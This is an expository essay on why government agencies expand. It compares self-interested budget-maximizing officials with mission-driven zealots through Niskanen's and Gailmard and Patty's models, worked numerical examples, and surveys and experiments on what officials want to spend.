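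Hult and Maranto (2010), in *Does Where You Stand Depend on Where You Sit?*, analysed Maranto's anonymous survey of senior career officials from that year. Maranto had asked 50 federal organisations for lists of such officials, and 14 supplied them. He sent questionnaires to 1,045 people and received 513 back. Hult and Maranto distinguished three possible influences on an official's attitudes: political ideology, commitment to the agency's mission and a material stake in the agency. The material stake, which includes a pension and skills useful mainly in that agency, gives officials a reason to prefer growth, since a growing agency offers more security and more chances of promotion.

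Hult and Maranto examined why some of these officials viewed President Reagan's political appointees more favourably than others did. More conservative and Republican officials were more favourable, but the correlation was only 0.30. The official's agency accounted for almost 25% of the variation. On a favourability scale with a maximum of 15, officials averaged 5.69 in the National Park Service and 10.63 in the Navy. The agency difference could reflect commitment to a mission, since Reagan's appointees supported some missions and opposed others. It could equally reflect budget cuts that threatened people's careers, or better appointees in some agencies than in others. The survey shows that an official's ideology and agency are worth measuring separately, but it doesn't show how much of the agency difference was due to zeal.

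### When the zealot and the careerist ask for the same budget

In the numerical example used for Niskanen's model, the sponsor will pay at most 100Q − 0.5Q² for Q units of an agency's work. An official who wants as much work done as possible keeps adding units until the programme costs as much as the sponsor would pay for it. If each unit costs c, this happens when

cQ = 100Q − 0.5Q², or Q = 2(100 − c).

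At a unit cost of 60, this gives 80 units and a budget of 4,800, the same as the budget-maximizer would propose, so one can't tell from the request which of them wrote it.

The two proposals differ only when a unit costs less than 50. A budget-maximizer never proposes more than 100 units, because the sponsor's payment peaks there, but an output-maximizer has no reason to stop at that point. At a unit cost of 40, the output-maximizer proposes 120 units for 4,800, which is 20% more work than the budget-maximizer proposes, on a budget 4% smaller.

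The next table compares four officials at a unit cost of 40. Its last column gives the value of the work to the sponsor minus the cost of producing it. Slack does not reduce this figure, because slack is a transfer from the sponsor to the agency's staff.

| What the official wants | Units of work | Budget | Slack | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit weighed against cost | 60 | 2,400 | 0 | 1,800 |
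| Most slack | 60 | 4,200 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Largest budget | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most work | 120 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |

The official who wants the most work wastes nothing and keeps nothing, yet has the worst result in the last column. The public pays for 60 units beyond the efficient number. These cost more than they are worth, and the loss cancels the whole gain from the first 60. The selfish officials leave some benefit, even if it goes only to their own staff. This comparison assumes that slack is worth its full cost to those who enjoy it. If it were worth nothing to them, the budget-maximizer and the slack-seeker would also leave no benefit.

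Even an official who considers costs can produce too much. If the official values every unit at z more than the sponsor does, their preferred output is 100 + z − c. With a unit cost c of 60, an official who agrees with the sponsor wants 40 units, and one who values each unit at 20 more wants 60. If z is 40, the official wants 80 units, as many as a colleague who ignores costs until the money runs out.

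The official asks for too much because their loyalty is narrow. The 60 that pays for the eightieth inspection could pay for something else, such as a vaccination programme. Statesmen count that loss, while zealots count only the extra inspection. An unselfish official can therefore ask for 40 units or for 80, depending on how much they value other people's work. Appointing officials who care less about money and rank would not correct this if they cared just as narrowly about inspections.

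### What can separate the two motives

Better auditing can make it harder to identify an official's motive. Suppose the sponsor can verify that each unit costs 40 and refuses to pay more, but still has to accept or reject the whole programme. Slack is now impossible, so the only way to get a larger budget is to do more work. The budget-maximizer's best proposal becomes 120 units for 4,800, the same as the zealot's. The sponsor no longer pays for slack, but the agency is even larger than before.

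A good fallback can have a similar effect. If the sponsor could instead have 20 units at their cost of 800, it would gain 1,000 and would reject any offer that gained it less. The zealot's largest acceptable programme is then 100 units for 4,000. The budget-maximizer would propose the same programme, because the sponsor would accept no larger budget. The fallback therefore reduces the zealot's excess and removes the budget-maximizer's slack.

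An observer could learn more if inspections became cheaper. Suppose a new method cut the cost of an inspection from 60 to 40. The zealot would use the saving to raise output from 80 units to 120 on an unchanged budget of 4,800. The budget-maximizer would raise output only to 100 units, obtain a budget of 5,000 and keep 1,000 as slack. The two agencies would have looked the same before the change, but an auditor who could see the true cost would now find a difference, at least until the sponsor acted on the audit and stopped paying for slack.

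Information that officials pass upwards is less helpful for telling the two motives apart, because a misleading estimate is consistent with either. Downs expected officials to distort what they report to their superiors, and to interpret orders in ways that benefit themselves, their section or the policies they hold sacred.

These results depend heavily on the all-or-nothing offer in Niskanen's original model. Miller and Moe showed that a legislature can keep a budget-maximizing agency from producing too much by bargaining with it, and this should also work on zealots wherever they would make the same proposal as a budget maximizer. If the sponsor in the example could insist on 40 units at a cost of 60 each, the official's enthusiasm would not affect the size of the programme.

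The zealot's slightly smaller budget at a unit cost of 40 also depends on the formula's assumption that work beyond 100 units has negative value to the sponsor, as it might if constant inspections disrupted food plants. If extra inspections were merely useless, the sponsor would still pay 5,000 for any number above 100. The zealot would then do 125 units for 5,000, and the two budgets would be equal, although the zealot would still do more work and leave no slack. A smaller budget request is therefore not a reliable sign of zeal.

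The example also assumes the sponsor's valuation is correct, which a zealot would dispute. Downs thought democracies tend to provide fewer government services than fully informed citizens would want. He added that their budgets might already be large enough to pay for the missing services, because agencies would work far more efficiently if everyone were well informed. If the legislature undervalues every inspection by 20 and each one costs 60, an official who asks for 60 inspections is asking for the right number, but 80 would still be too many.

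## Why agencies fill with believers and which controls reach them

Niskanen thought zealots usually lose arguments inside government, and Downs thought they rarely reach the top. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty came to nearly the opposite conclusion about career experts. They argued that a legislature that wants expert officials will end up with ones who care about policy, because nobody else finds the training worthwhile.

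Some expertise, such as knowledge of an agency's records, procedures and detailed policies, is worth little outside government. An official who spends years acquiring it takes a risk, since the agency may dismiss her or use her work for ends she dislikes. American civil service rules leave little room for bonuses, so the legislature has to offer her some other incentive to acquire it.

### Discretion as payment

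The model is a game between a legislature and an official that lasts two periods. The legislature wants a particular policy outcome. A zealot, meaning here any official who cares about policy, wants a somewhat different one, while a slacker cares only about pay and the cost of training. The legislature knows how common zealots are but can't tell who is one. The game runs as follows:

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion, which is a limit on how far she may move policy in either direction.
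2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert.
3. Circumstances change in a way that affects the outcome. An expert sees the change before she acts, and a non-expert has to guess.
4. The official chooses a policy within her limits.
5. She decides whether to stay or to take a better-paid job outside government. If she wants to stay, she keeps her post with a probability that depends on how secure civil service jobs are.
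6. The legislature sets discretion for the second period, knowing whether the official is an expert. If she has gone, a newcomer takes over.

A slacker will leave after the first period because the outside job pays more. She never trains, because training would be worth nothing in that job and she doesn't care how policy turns out. A zealot cares how policy turns out even after she leaves. If she left, a newcomer who probably knows less would make the decisions, so staying as an expert and making them herself can be worth more to her than the extra pay.

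The legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows to be untrained, because she would move policy towards her own views while knowing no more than the legislature does. It gives an expert some discretion because she can adapt policy to circumstances, even though she will also move it a little towards her own views. The legislature doesn't have to promise this discretion in advance, because granting it is in the legislature's own interest once an expert is in the post.

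Suppose that, on a scale of how strict food inspection is, the legislature wants 0 and a zealot wants 4. Circumstances lower the result by 10, leave it unchanged or raise it by 10, with equal probability. The official can adjust policy to offset this, up to her limit. The legislature and the zealot each lose one point for every point between the result and their target.

| Who decides | Limit on adjustment | Possible results | Legislature's average loss | Zealot's average loss |
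|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any official | 0 | −10, 0, 10 | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| Untrained zealot | 10 | −6, 4, 14 | 8.00 | 6.67 |
| Expert zealot | 10 | 0, 4, 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Expert zealot | 14 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Expert with no views of her own | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The legislature does best to give an expert zealot a limit of 10. If only one newcomer in five is a zealot, it should give newcomers no discretion at all. A limit of 10 for all of them would produce an average loss of 6.93, compared with 6.67 for no discretion. (This follows Gailmard and Patty in assuming that untrained slackers make the same choices as untrained zealots.)

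Now suppose that training lowers the official's payoff by the equivalent of 3 points and that the outside job pays 2 points more. A zealot who trains and stays reduces her second-period loss from 8.00 to 1.33, a gain of 6.67. After subtracting the training and the lost pay, she is 1.67 better off. A slacker who did the same would be 5 worse off, because she gains nothing from the discretion.

This calculation assumes that the zealot is sure to keep her job. She pays for the training whether or not she keeps the job, so with these figures she will train only if her chance of keeping it is above about 64%. In this model, job protection helps make officials willing to learn, though critics often blame it for inefficiency in government.

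### Expertise without neutrality

In the table, the legislature does best with an expert who has no views of her own. Reformers who designed the American civil service hoped for such officials, but none exist in the model, because an official without views has no reason to train. Gailmard and Patty concluded that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all".

The legislature may get no expertise from its officials. They won't train if their jobs are too insecure, if outside pay is much higher or if the training costs too much. The legislature will refuse to give them discretion if their aims are very far from its own. Expertise can also fail to develop when zealots are too common, because a zealot who expects an equally committed expert to replace her can take a better-paid outside job and leave the work to her successor.

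The conclusion depends on some disagreement between officials and the legislature. If both wanted the same outcome, zealots would train and then do what the legislature wished. It also depends on the legislature being unable to reward training with money or punish officials for bad results. The model explains only growth in discretion. It includes no reason for a zealot to ask for more staff, although an official who has gained control over food inspection may well want more inspectors too.

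Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, relaxed one of these assumptions by letting an agency set its own wages and promotion standards. Zealots still filled the senior posts, but how they got there depended on the outside job market. Where skills have little value elsewhere, as with meat inspectors, zealots train for promotion while slackers stay in junior jobs. Bank examiners' skills are valuable to banks, so both groups train, and the slackers then leave for higher pay.

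Cameron and colleagues illustrated this with two offices of the US Treasury. In 2011, 4.6% of employees left the office that manages the public debt, and 8.7% left the one that regulates national banks. Many of the bank examiners who left did so in their first ten years, around the time they sit a professional examination. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that those who left cared less about bank regulation than those who stayed.

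### What surveys show about agencies' politics

If people sort themselves into agencies whose work they believe in, agencies should differ in outlook. For *Separated Powers in the United States*, Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues sent a survey to 7,448 senior federal administrators in 2007–08, and a third replied. The researchers asked how they would have voted on 14 measures that came before Congress in 2006, and used the answers to place officials, legislators and President George W. Bush on a single scale, with higher scores for more conservative views.

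The median career official scored −0.05, close to the middle, and the median political appointee scored 0.30. Bush scored 0.85 and the median Senate Democrat −0.71. Officials in the military services, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security were the most conservative on average. Those at the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Labor Relations Board and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the most liberal.

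People seem to gather in agencies whose work suits their politics, though a single survey can't show whether they arrived with these views or acquired them on the job. The average views in most agencies also fell between those of the two parties, which doesn't suggest extremism. Clinton and colleagues avoided asking about the agencies' own work, so they measured general ideology rather than mission zeal, and an official with moderate politics could still be passionate about clean food.

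They also tested Gailmard and Patty's model on 207 laws Congress passed in 2005 and 2006, assuming that a shorter law leaves an agency more discretion. They expected discretion to increase with disagreement at first, because Congress has to keep its experts, and to fall once disagreement became too great. The results fit this pattern, but the effects were small. Laws were about 3.5% shorter at an average level of disagreement than at none, and about 1.4% longer at the highest level than at the average.

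The researchers found no detectable link between discretion and an agency's expertise, which they measured by its shares of technical and professional staff. This is a problem for the theory, since discretion is supposed to produce expertise. However, word counts are a crude measure of discretion, and the test covered only one Congress. Overall, the test offers the theory weak support at best.

### Committed to what?

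Committed officials aren't necessarily generous to the people their agency deals with. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that an agency often does better with biased officials, and that the useful bias is sometimes against its clients (the people whose cases officials decide, such as patients, taxpayers or suspects).

In his model, the official has to work to find out what each client deserves, and her superior can't observe how hard she tries. Much of her motivation therefore has to come from her feelings about the client. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a sympathetic doctor will diagnose him carefully. But a tax cheat benefits from a careless investigation, so an inspector who sympathised with tax cheats would have less reason to be thorough than one who disliked them.

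Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials, because clients complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful approvals. A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives a formula for this effect. Suppose a visa is worth 10 to an applicant who deserves it and 6 to one who doesn't, and the two kinds of applicant are equally common. Suppose also that reviewers reverse 60% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful approvals.

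An official who takes more care spares deserving applicants some refusals that would have stood, a gain to them of 10 × 0.4 = 4. She also denies undeserving applicants some approvals that would have stood, a loss to them of 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Applicants as a group lose from her care, so an official hostile to them has more reason to be careful. If reviewers caught only 10% of both errors, the gain would be 9 and the loss 5.4, and a sympathetic official would take more care than a hostile one.

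The draft cites older studies of how officials in different jobs see their work. In a 1964 survey of social workers, 83% saw service to clients as an important goal, but only 9% mentioned obligations to taxpayers or help for the general public. Another study found that their greatest complaint was a lack of resources for helping clients. Police officers complained instead about restrictive criminal procedure and the public's lack of support in convicting suspects. Both groups could be strongly committed, but their complaints suggest that social workers would want a larger budget and police officers would want more discretion. The jobs may have created these attitudes rather than attracted people who already held them.

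Prendergast modelled decisions about individual cases, not budgets, so he did not predict what committed officials would ask a legislature for. But his argument weakens the assumption that they want to spend more. A benefits officer who distrusts claimants might want a smaller programme with more investigators.

Prendergast also doubted that an agency would attract the bias it needs. Suppose a welfare office wants strict officials. Strict people apply to enforce the rules, but lenient people also apply, hoping to soften them. People with no strong feelings may stay away if the pay is modest. The office then fills with believers who disagree, so no single cause drives it to expand. Prendergast expected this only where officials have real discretion and care about the outcome, and thought it unlikely at an office that issues driving licences.

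### Officials who disagree with their leaders

An agency's leaders can change much faster than its career staff. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career officials, the difference was only 0.2 points. Many career officials therefore spend years working for a president they would not have voted for.

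To see whether this affects their work, the researchers linked 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and construction for the government, to 1,079,923 contracts from 2004 to 2019. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under other presidents, which ruled out fixed differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans. The data excluded the Defense Department.

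The average contract ran over its initial cost by 18.6%. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. For contracts of at least $25,000 the difference was 1.8%, and for smaller ones it was too small to distinguish from zero. Belonging to different parties had no significant effect on delays overall, but among contracts planned to last at least 148 days, delays under mismatched officers were about 4% longer than average. The effect on costs was about the same size when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama.

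Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that the officers were getting harder contracts or worse career prospects under presidents they opposed. They thought lower morale was the most likely cause. In a large government survey, employees in groups with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of mission when a Democrat was president. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey didn't record anyone's party, so the researchers had to estimate it from sex, minority status and department.

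The contract data are valuable because they record what officials did rather than what they said about themselves. They show that officials care about more than pay, which is a premise of the zealot models. But party affiliation is only a rough measure of belief in an agency's work, and a cost overrun isn't an attempt to expand the agency. Some officials resist leaders they oppose, or resign, but the typical procurement officer in that position kept working and did the job slightly less well.

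### Controls sorted by motive

A legislature that wants to limit an agency's expansion usually can't tell whether mission zeal or self-interest is causing it. Some controls work only on self-interest, while others limit what any official can obtain, whatever their motive.

| Control | Effect on self-interest | Effect on mission zeal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating pay from budget | Removes one reward for growth | None | Small, if the level of pay stays the same |
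| Independent cost information | Exposes slack | Reveals when extra work costs more than it is worth | Auditing |
| Narrow discretion | Leaves less room for perquisites | Leaves less room to bend policy | Expertise |
| Rival advisers | Expose padded requests | Expose one-sided requests | Effort and expertise |
| Fixed ceiling on budget or staff | Stops growth but not slack | Stops growth | Slow response to new needs |

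Breaking the link between an official's rank and the size of her staff would weaken only her selfish reasons to expand the agency. Even this effect may be small, since Johnson and Libecap found that federal salaries barely rise as agencies grow.

Both cutting and raising pay carry risks. In the inspection example, zealots would stop training if the outside job paid over 3.67 points more, so a legislature that cut salaries to discourage careerists could lose its experts. The draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* shows that higher pay can attract more people who are there for the money, which can lower average effort.

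A sponsor that knows the true cost of the work can refuse to pay for slack, with little risk of reducing a zealot's effort. This knowledge limits the size of a zealot's programme only if the sponsor can also insist on a smaller one.

**Narrow discretion.** In the strictness example, the legislature might reduce the expert's limit from 10 to 6 to stop her from bending policy. She would still train and stay, but she could adjust less for circumstances, and the legislature's average loss would rise from 2.67 to 4.00. At a limit of 5, the training would no longer be worth it to her, so she would leave. The legislature's loss would then rise to 6.67, the same as with no expert. Narrow limits make more sense where circumstances change little, because there is less for an expert to know.

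**Rival advisers.** A second opinion can catch both a careerist's padding and a zealot's one-sidedness. Cameron and colleagues modelled something close to this, with a political head whose staff independently review career managers' proposals. In one of their examples, two thirds of the projects a manager considers good are also good by the head's standards. With the manager's expertise held constant, their formulas give her a 67% chance of finding a good project if nobody reviews her work. The chance falls to 59% if the head's staff review a third of her proposals and to 44% if they review all of them, because she expects more rejections and tries less hard.

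In this example, the best amount of review for the head was still one third. The right amount of review rises with disagreement, and the head then also demands less expertise for promotion, because an expert who wants different things is less useful. With full agreement, the best policy in the model is no review and a promotion standard of about 5.6 on its scale of expertise. With agreement on two thirds of projects, the standard is 2.7. With agreement on 40%, it is 0.9 and the head's staff review everything. These figures illustrate a theory and don't measure any real agency, but they suggest that rival advisers reduce expertise most in the agencies where a sponsor most wants them.

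**Fixed ceilings.** A spending ceiling works even if the sponsor doesn't know officials' motives. In the earlier example, where each inspection costs 60, a zealot and a budget-maximizer would both produce the efficient 40 inspections if the sponsor refused to spend more than 2,400. An official who wanted slack could still offer about 28 inspections for the same 2,400 and keep about 730, so the sponsor would also need to know what inspections cost. A fixed ceiling also doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If an outbreak of illness made every inspection worth 20 more, the efficient number would rise to 60, and the public would lose 200 in net benefit if the sponsor kept to the ceiling.

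A ceiling on staff needn't reduce discretion. A legislature could fix the number of inspectors and leave the chief free to decide which plants they visit. That would preserve much of a zealot's reason to learn the job. The 2011 food safety law came closer to the opposite, with an inspection schedule that limited discretion and a target for more staff.

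## What officials want: surveys and an experiment on budgets

Researchers have tested two predictions about bureaucratic expansion by asking people what they would spend, and neither has held up well. The first follows from Niskanen's original assumption that every agency head wants the largest budget on offer. A survey of agency heads should then find hardly any who want no growth. The second is that people who score high on public service motivation (PSM) should set larger budgets than people who score low, if public spirit drives expansion.

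### Do public-spirited people set larger budgets?

The public administration scholar Donald Moynihan tested the second prediction in a 2013 experiment, *Does Public Service Motivation Lead to Budget Maximization?* As Chung, Rhee and Liu describe it in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Approaches on Public Service Motivation*, Moynihan gave 140 American students a short fictional scenario with the past budgets of several programmes and asked them to make budget decisions. Some programmes, such as welfare support and social services, ought to appeal to people with high PSM. The students then answered a questionnaire about their PSM. High scorers did not set significantly larger budgets than low scorers.

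The experiment tested only whether public spirit alone makes people spend more. It could not test self-interest, because the students had no agency to run, no staff and no prospect of promotion. A link between public spirit and spending should have been fairly easy to find, since the students gave up nothing by setting a larger fictional budget. In a 2016 experiment that Chung and colleagues also describe, Markus Tepe had 208 German students play a trust game for small sums of money. Students with higher PSM trusted their partners more, but PSM did not seem to influence their choice of degree. Tepe concluded that PSM is more likely to affect decisions that require little personal sacrifice than those that require a lot.

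A sample of 140 can miss a modest link. A simple correlation between two measures would have to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, an experiment of this size would miss it about a third of the time, and if it were 0.1, nearly four times in five. Moynihan's result is evidence against a strong link between PSM and budgets, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

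Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. PSM questionnaires measure compassion, which might make a student generous to a welfare programme, and commitment to the public interest, which might make the same student careful with taxpayers' money. Perry's overall scores similarly hid opposite links between parts of PSM and ideology.

Moynihan chose the scenario but not the students' motives, so high scorers may also have differed from low scorers in their politics, religion or experience of welfare programmes. Any of these differences could have affected their budgets.

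Chung and colleagues raise a different problem. Moynihan measured PSM after the budget task, so the task may have influenced the answers. Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster, in *The Causal Effect of Public Service Motivation on Ethical Behaviour*, showed that question order can matter. They surveyed thousands of Chilean officials about PSM and ethical conduct, and randomly varied which questions came first. Officials who had just answered the PSM questions gave different answers about ethics from those who had not.

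This could have biased Moynihan's result in either direction. Students who had just been generous to social services might have claimed more public spirit to match, creating a link where none existed, while students who had just cut those services might have claimed more to make up for it, hiding a real link. Asking about PSM first might instead have nudged the students towards generosity.

The experiment also used students rather than officials, as most experiments in this field do. Of the 26 that Chung and colleagues reviewed, only six relied on public employees alone, and only Moynihan's measured budget size. *Behavioral-Experimental Public Budgeting and Financial Management* (Mohr and Kearney 2021) lists 17 papers reporting experiments on budgeting and public finance. The participants included voters, students, 57 legislators, 844 Danish city councillors and some civil servants. The experiments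 with civil servants were about contracting and following rules. None of the 17 papers measured how large agency officials would like their own budgets to be.

### Senior executives and the public

In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat*, Dolan (2002) compared the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the federal civil service. Dolan collected the data through surveys and interviews in 1996 and 1997.

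According to Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, the executives and the public agreed on which kinds of programme should have priority but not on how much to spend. The executives favoured more spending than the public did on only two of the 15 programmes in the survey, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted more spending, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives.

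The executives did not favour their own departments either. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which fell under their department. They thought public schools, which fell outside it, deserved an increase more than these programmes did. Dolan argued that self-serving budget-maximizers would have shown a larger gap between the spending they wanted for their own programmes and for everyone else's.

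Zealots would have shown that gap too. An official who believed in AIDS research above all would hardly have put schools first. The executives' answers look most like those Downs's statesmen would give.

However, executives who wanted less spending than the public did not necessarily want cuts. An executive who wanted Social Security spending to stay the same would count as more frugal than a citizen who wanted it to rise. The public's wishes may also be a poor standard. Dolan noted that most Americans tell pollsters the government is wasteful but show little restraint when asked about particular programmes. Executives know more about what the government already spends and what is politically possible.

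Experiments on voters suggest that this knowledge matters. In a 1982 study that Mohr and Kearney describe, Ted Arrington and David Jordan questioned 150 randomly chosen voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, and told some of them what each local service cost per person. The information significantly changed which services they wanted to fund. William Simonsen and Mark Robbins ran a similar exercise in Eugene, Oregon, and found that residents supported a service less once they knew its cost. Dolan's citizens might have moved closer to the executives if they had known the costs. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect what executives know about costs rather than a lack of ambition.

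The survey covered broad areas of policy, where much of the money goes to recipients outside the department, such as pensioners, hospitals and universities. Dunleavy would not have expected self-interested officials to care much about this money. An executive could oppose higher pensions and still want more staff. Dolan's results are good evidence against the idea that officials want every budget to rise, but much weaker evidence about what they want for the part of the budget they can use themselves.

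They also cover only the top of the civil service. If Downs was right that zealots rarely reach the top, the people most devoted to AIDS research may have worked several grades below anyone Dolan surveyed.

### State agency heads who want no growth

The longest record of what agency heads want comes from the American State Administrators Project, a series of surveys that the political scientist Deil Wright directed for decades. According to *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy* (Palus and Yackee 2017), the surveys began in the 1960s and continued twice a decade until 2008. The respondents ran agencies, so they resemble the official in Niskanen's model more closely than Moynihan's students do.

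Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, analysed eight of these surveys, from 1964 to 1998. They looked at whether agency heads wanted to expand their own agency's programmes and spending, and whether they wanted to expand the whole state budget. A "substantial proportion" wanted no expansion in one or the other. Preferences varied widely within each survey and shifted over time, so Bowling and colleagues placed agency heads on a continuum from minimizers to maximizers and related their positions to Downs's types.

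Asking about both budgets is more informative than asking about one. The table shows which of Downs's types might give each pair of answers.

| Own agency | Whole state budget | Who might answer this way |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Expand | A statesman who thinks government does too little, or a climber who expects a share of any increase |
| Expand | Don't expand | A zealot, an advocate or a climber |
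| Don't expand | Expand | A statesman who thinks other agencies need the money more |
| Don't expand | Don't expand | A conserver, or a statesman who thinks government is already large enough |

Only one pair of answers, growth for other agencies but not one's own, is hard to reconcile with self-interest. Zealots and climbers give the same answers in the second row for the same reason they write the same budget request. In the last row, a conserver who wants a quiet life gives the same answers as a statesman who wants to spare the taxpayer. The surveys are therefore much better at showing that agency heads differ than at showing why.

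Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, looked for the reasons in eight surveys of about 9,500 administrators in total, conducted from 1974 to 2008. Earlier researchers had mostly studied officials who wanted growth, but Arapis and Bowling studied those who wanted none, either for their agency or for the state, and found a notable number of them. They used multi-level regression to separate the effects of an administrator's own characteristics from those of the setting.

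Administrators' characteristics and attitudes helped explain which of them wanted no growth, as did governors, the groups an agency serves, and the state's budgeting rules and finances. Only some of these influences persisted throughout the period.

This makes it harder to infer an official's motive from a stated preference. Suppose the food-safety chief told a researcher in a good year that she wanted 100 more inspectors and told another in a recession that she wanted none. She might still believe in inspection as much as before, but have concluded that the state could not afford more inspectors or that the governor would punish her for asking. A careerist would have reason to give the same two answers, since there is little to gain from campaigning for money that doesn't exist.

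The state surveys rule out the claim that every agency head wants the largest possible budget. Niskanen had dropped that claim by the 1990s, and his revised theory is easier to reconcile with these results. An official who wants slack might be content with last year's budget if the work could be done for less, and the surveys did not measure slack. The results are also consistent with mission zeal, provided that only some officials have it.

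### What officials want and what they request

Arapis and Bowling point out that administrators may request more or less than they want. They regard preferences as the goals officials start from when they plan a request.

Officials who don't want growth may still request it as a bargaining tactic. Suppose the food-safety chief is content with her 430 inspectors but expects the legislature to cut a tenth from whatever she proposes. To keep 430, she has to ask for 478, an increase of 11%. Someone reading the budget documents would take her for an empire-builder, though she would count as a minimizer if she answered a survey honestly.

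Officials can also request less than they want. If the governor has ordered agencies to keep their requests flat, a chief who badly wants 100 more inspectors will ask for only the current 430. The Office of Management and Budget can hold down federal agencies' requests in the same way.

These gaps limit how far the surveys count against Niskanen, whose model predicts what agencies propose and obtain. Officials with modest preferences could still push budgets up if they all padded their requests because they expected cuts. That would be a third explanation of expansion, in which neither self-interest nor mission zeal matters much. A legislature could reduce such padding by cutting less predictably or by rewarding agencies whose past requests were accurate.

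The budgets officials say they prefer are usually better evidence of motive than the budgets they request, because stated preferences are less strategic. But officials still choose what to tell a researcher. Agency heads know that many voters think government is wasteful, so some may have said they wanted smaller budgets than they really did.

### Can a questionnaire measure motive?

Neither Dolan's survey nor the questions about expansion covered officials' reasons for their preferences. Researchers who study PSM do try to measure motives, but nearly always by asking people to describe themselves. Chung and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 experiments on the effects of PSM relied on such self-reports.

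People tend to give answers that their society approves of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Seung Hyun Kim and Sangmook Kim used a list experiment to look for it in PSM scores. In a list experiment, researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second random group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. Nobody has to reveal a view on any particular statement, but the difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% would hold the sensitive view. If 85% claimed to hold it when asked openly, the exaggeration would be 25 percentage points.

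Those figures are invented, but Kim and Kim did find considerable exaggeration of PSM in South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, with samples of about 2,400 people in each country. John Marvel and William Resh compared self-reports with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how people sort words, and found only a weak correlation. It isn't clear which measure is closer to a person's real motives, since the implicit test may measure something else.

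Exaggeration could help explain why Moynihan found no link. If nearly everyone claims to be public-spirited, the scores bunch near the top, and a researcher has trouble telling who is committed and who is just giving the expected answer.

PSM scores do predict some behaviour. In a 2016 study by Marc Esteve and colleagues, 263 Dutch students decided how much to contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone, and those with higher PSM contributed more. *Are future bureaucrats more prosocial?* tested 252 German students, and the high scorers gave more money to a partner who could not refuse or retaliate. *Public Service Motivation as a Predictor of Corruption, Dishonesty, and Altruism* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2022) compared PSM scores with behaviour in paid games among about 1,870 students in Russia and Ukraine. PSM was more clearly linked to altruism than to honesty.

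These games measure what people do with their own money, but an agency head spends the public's. Someone who would give a stranger half of a small prize might be strict about a budget that other people pay for. The students' generosity in the games is consistent with Moynihan's finding. It also suggests that his result was not due simply to PSM scores being meaningless.

Inferring officials' motives from their behaviour is also difficult. Ege's *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want* (2020) reviewed 39 recent articles about the staff of international organisations. Of these, 25 mainly portrayed officials as pursuing their organisation's collective goals. The other 14 portrayed them as serving narrower interests, but few emphasised personal material gains such as jobs and promotion.

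Some of the articles took officials' preferences from theory and did not test them, so the count does not measure the evidence for public spirit. Ege's categories also do not match the distinction between self-interest and mission zeal. He counted "mission creep", in which an organisation drifts into new tasks, as a result of self-centred goals. Officials who extend their organisation's work because they believe in it would probably fall into the same group as those who want to protect their jobs. Ege thought behaviour was not always a reliable guide to preferences, and recommended more experiments.

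### Looking for zeal in particular

If some people with high PSM scores are zealots for one programme, an average could easily hide their larger requests. Suppose that budget requests have a standard deviation of 10%, and that among the higher-scoring half of 140 people, one in five is a zealot who asks for 10% more than everyone else. The higher-scoring half would then ask for only 2% more on average than the lower-scoring half, a difference that an experiment of Moynihan's size would detect about one time in five.

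A better test would measure commitment to the work in question. *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* shows this is possible. Sheheryar Banuri and Philip Keefer studied 1,700 Indonesian students heading for public or private employment, using a measure of motivation that exactly matched the mission of the organisation in their experiment. They examined pay and effort, but a researcher could use the same approach with budgets. For example, food inspectors might reveal how much they would give up for safer food, and then decide how many inspectors their agency should request.

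Researchers could also try to strengthen the motive and see whether budget requests rise. Mogens Jin Pedersen did a similar experiment with 528 Danish students in 2015, but measured time instead of money. Students who read a sentence saying that their participation would help citizens in need or serve the public interest were willing to spend longer on the task than students who read no such sentence. An experimenter could remind a random half of an agency's staff about the people their programme had helped, then ask everyone to draft next year's budget. Because the split would be random, differences in politics or personality could not easily explain the result.

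To separate zeal from self-interest, researchers would have to offer officials an option in which somebody else does more of the agency's work, like the state inspectors offered to the food-safety chief. Economists already have a suitable method, the choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in several ways. Researchers can estimate from these choices how much weight people give to each feature, without asking about their motives.

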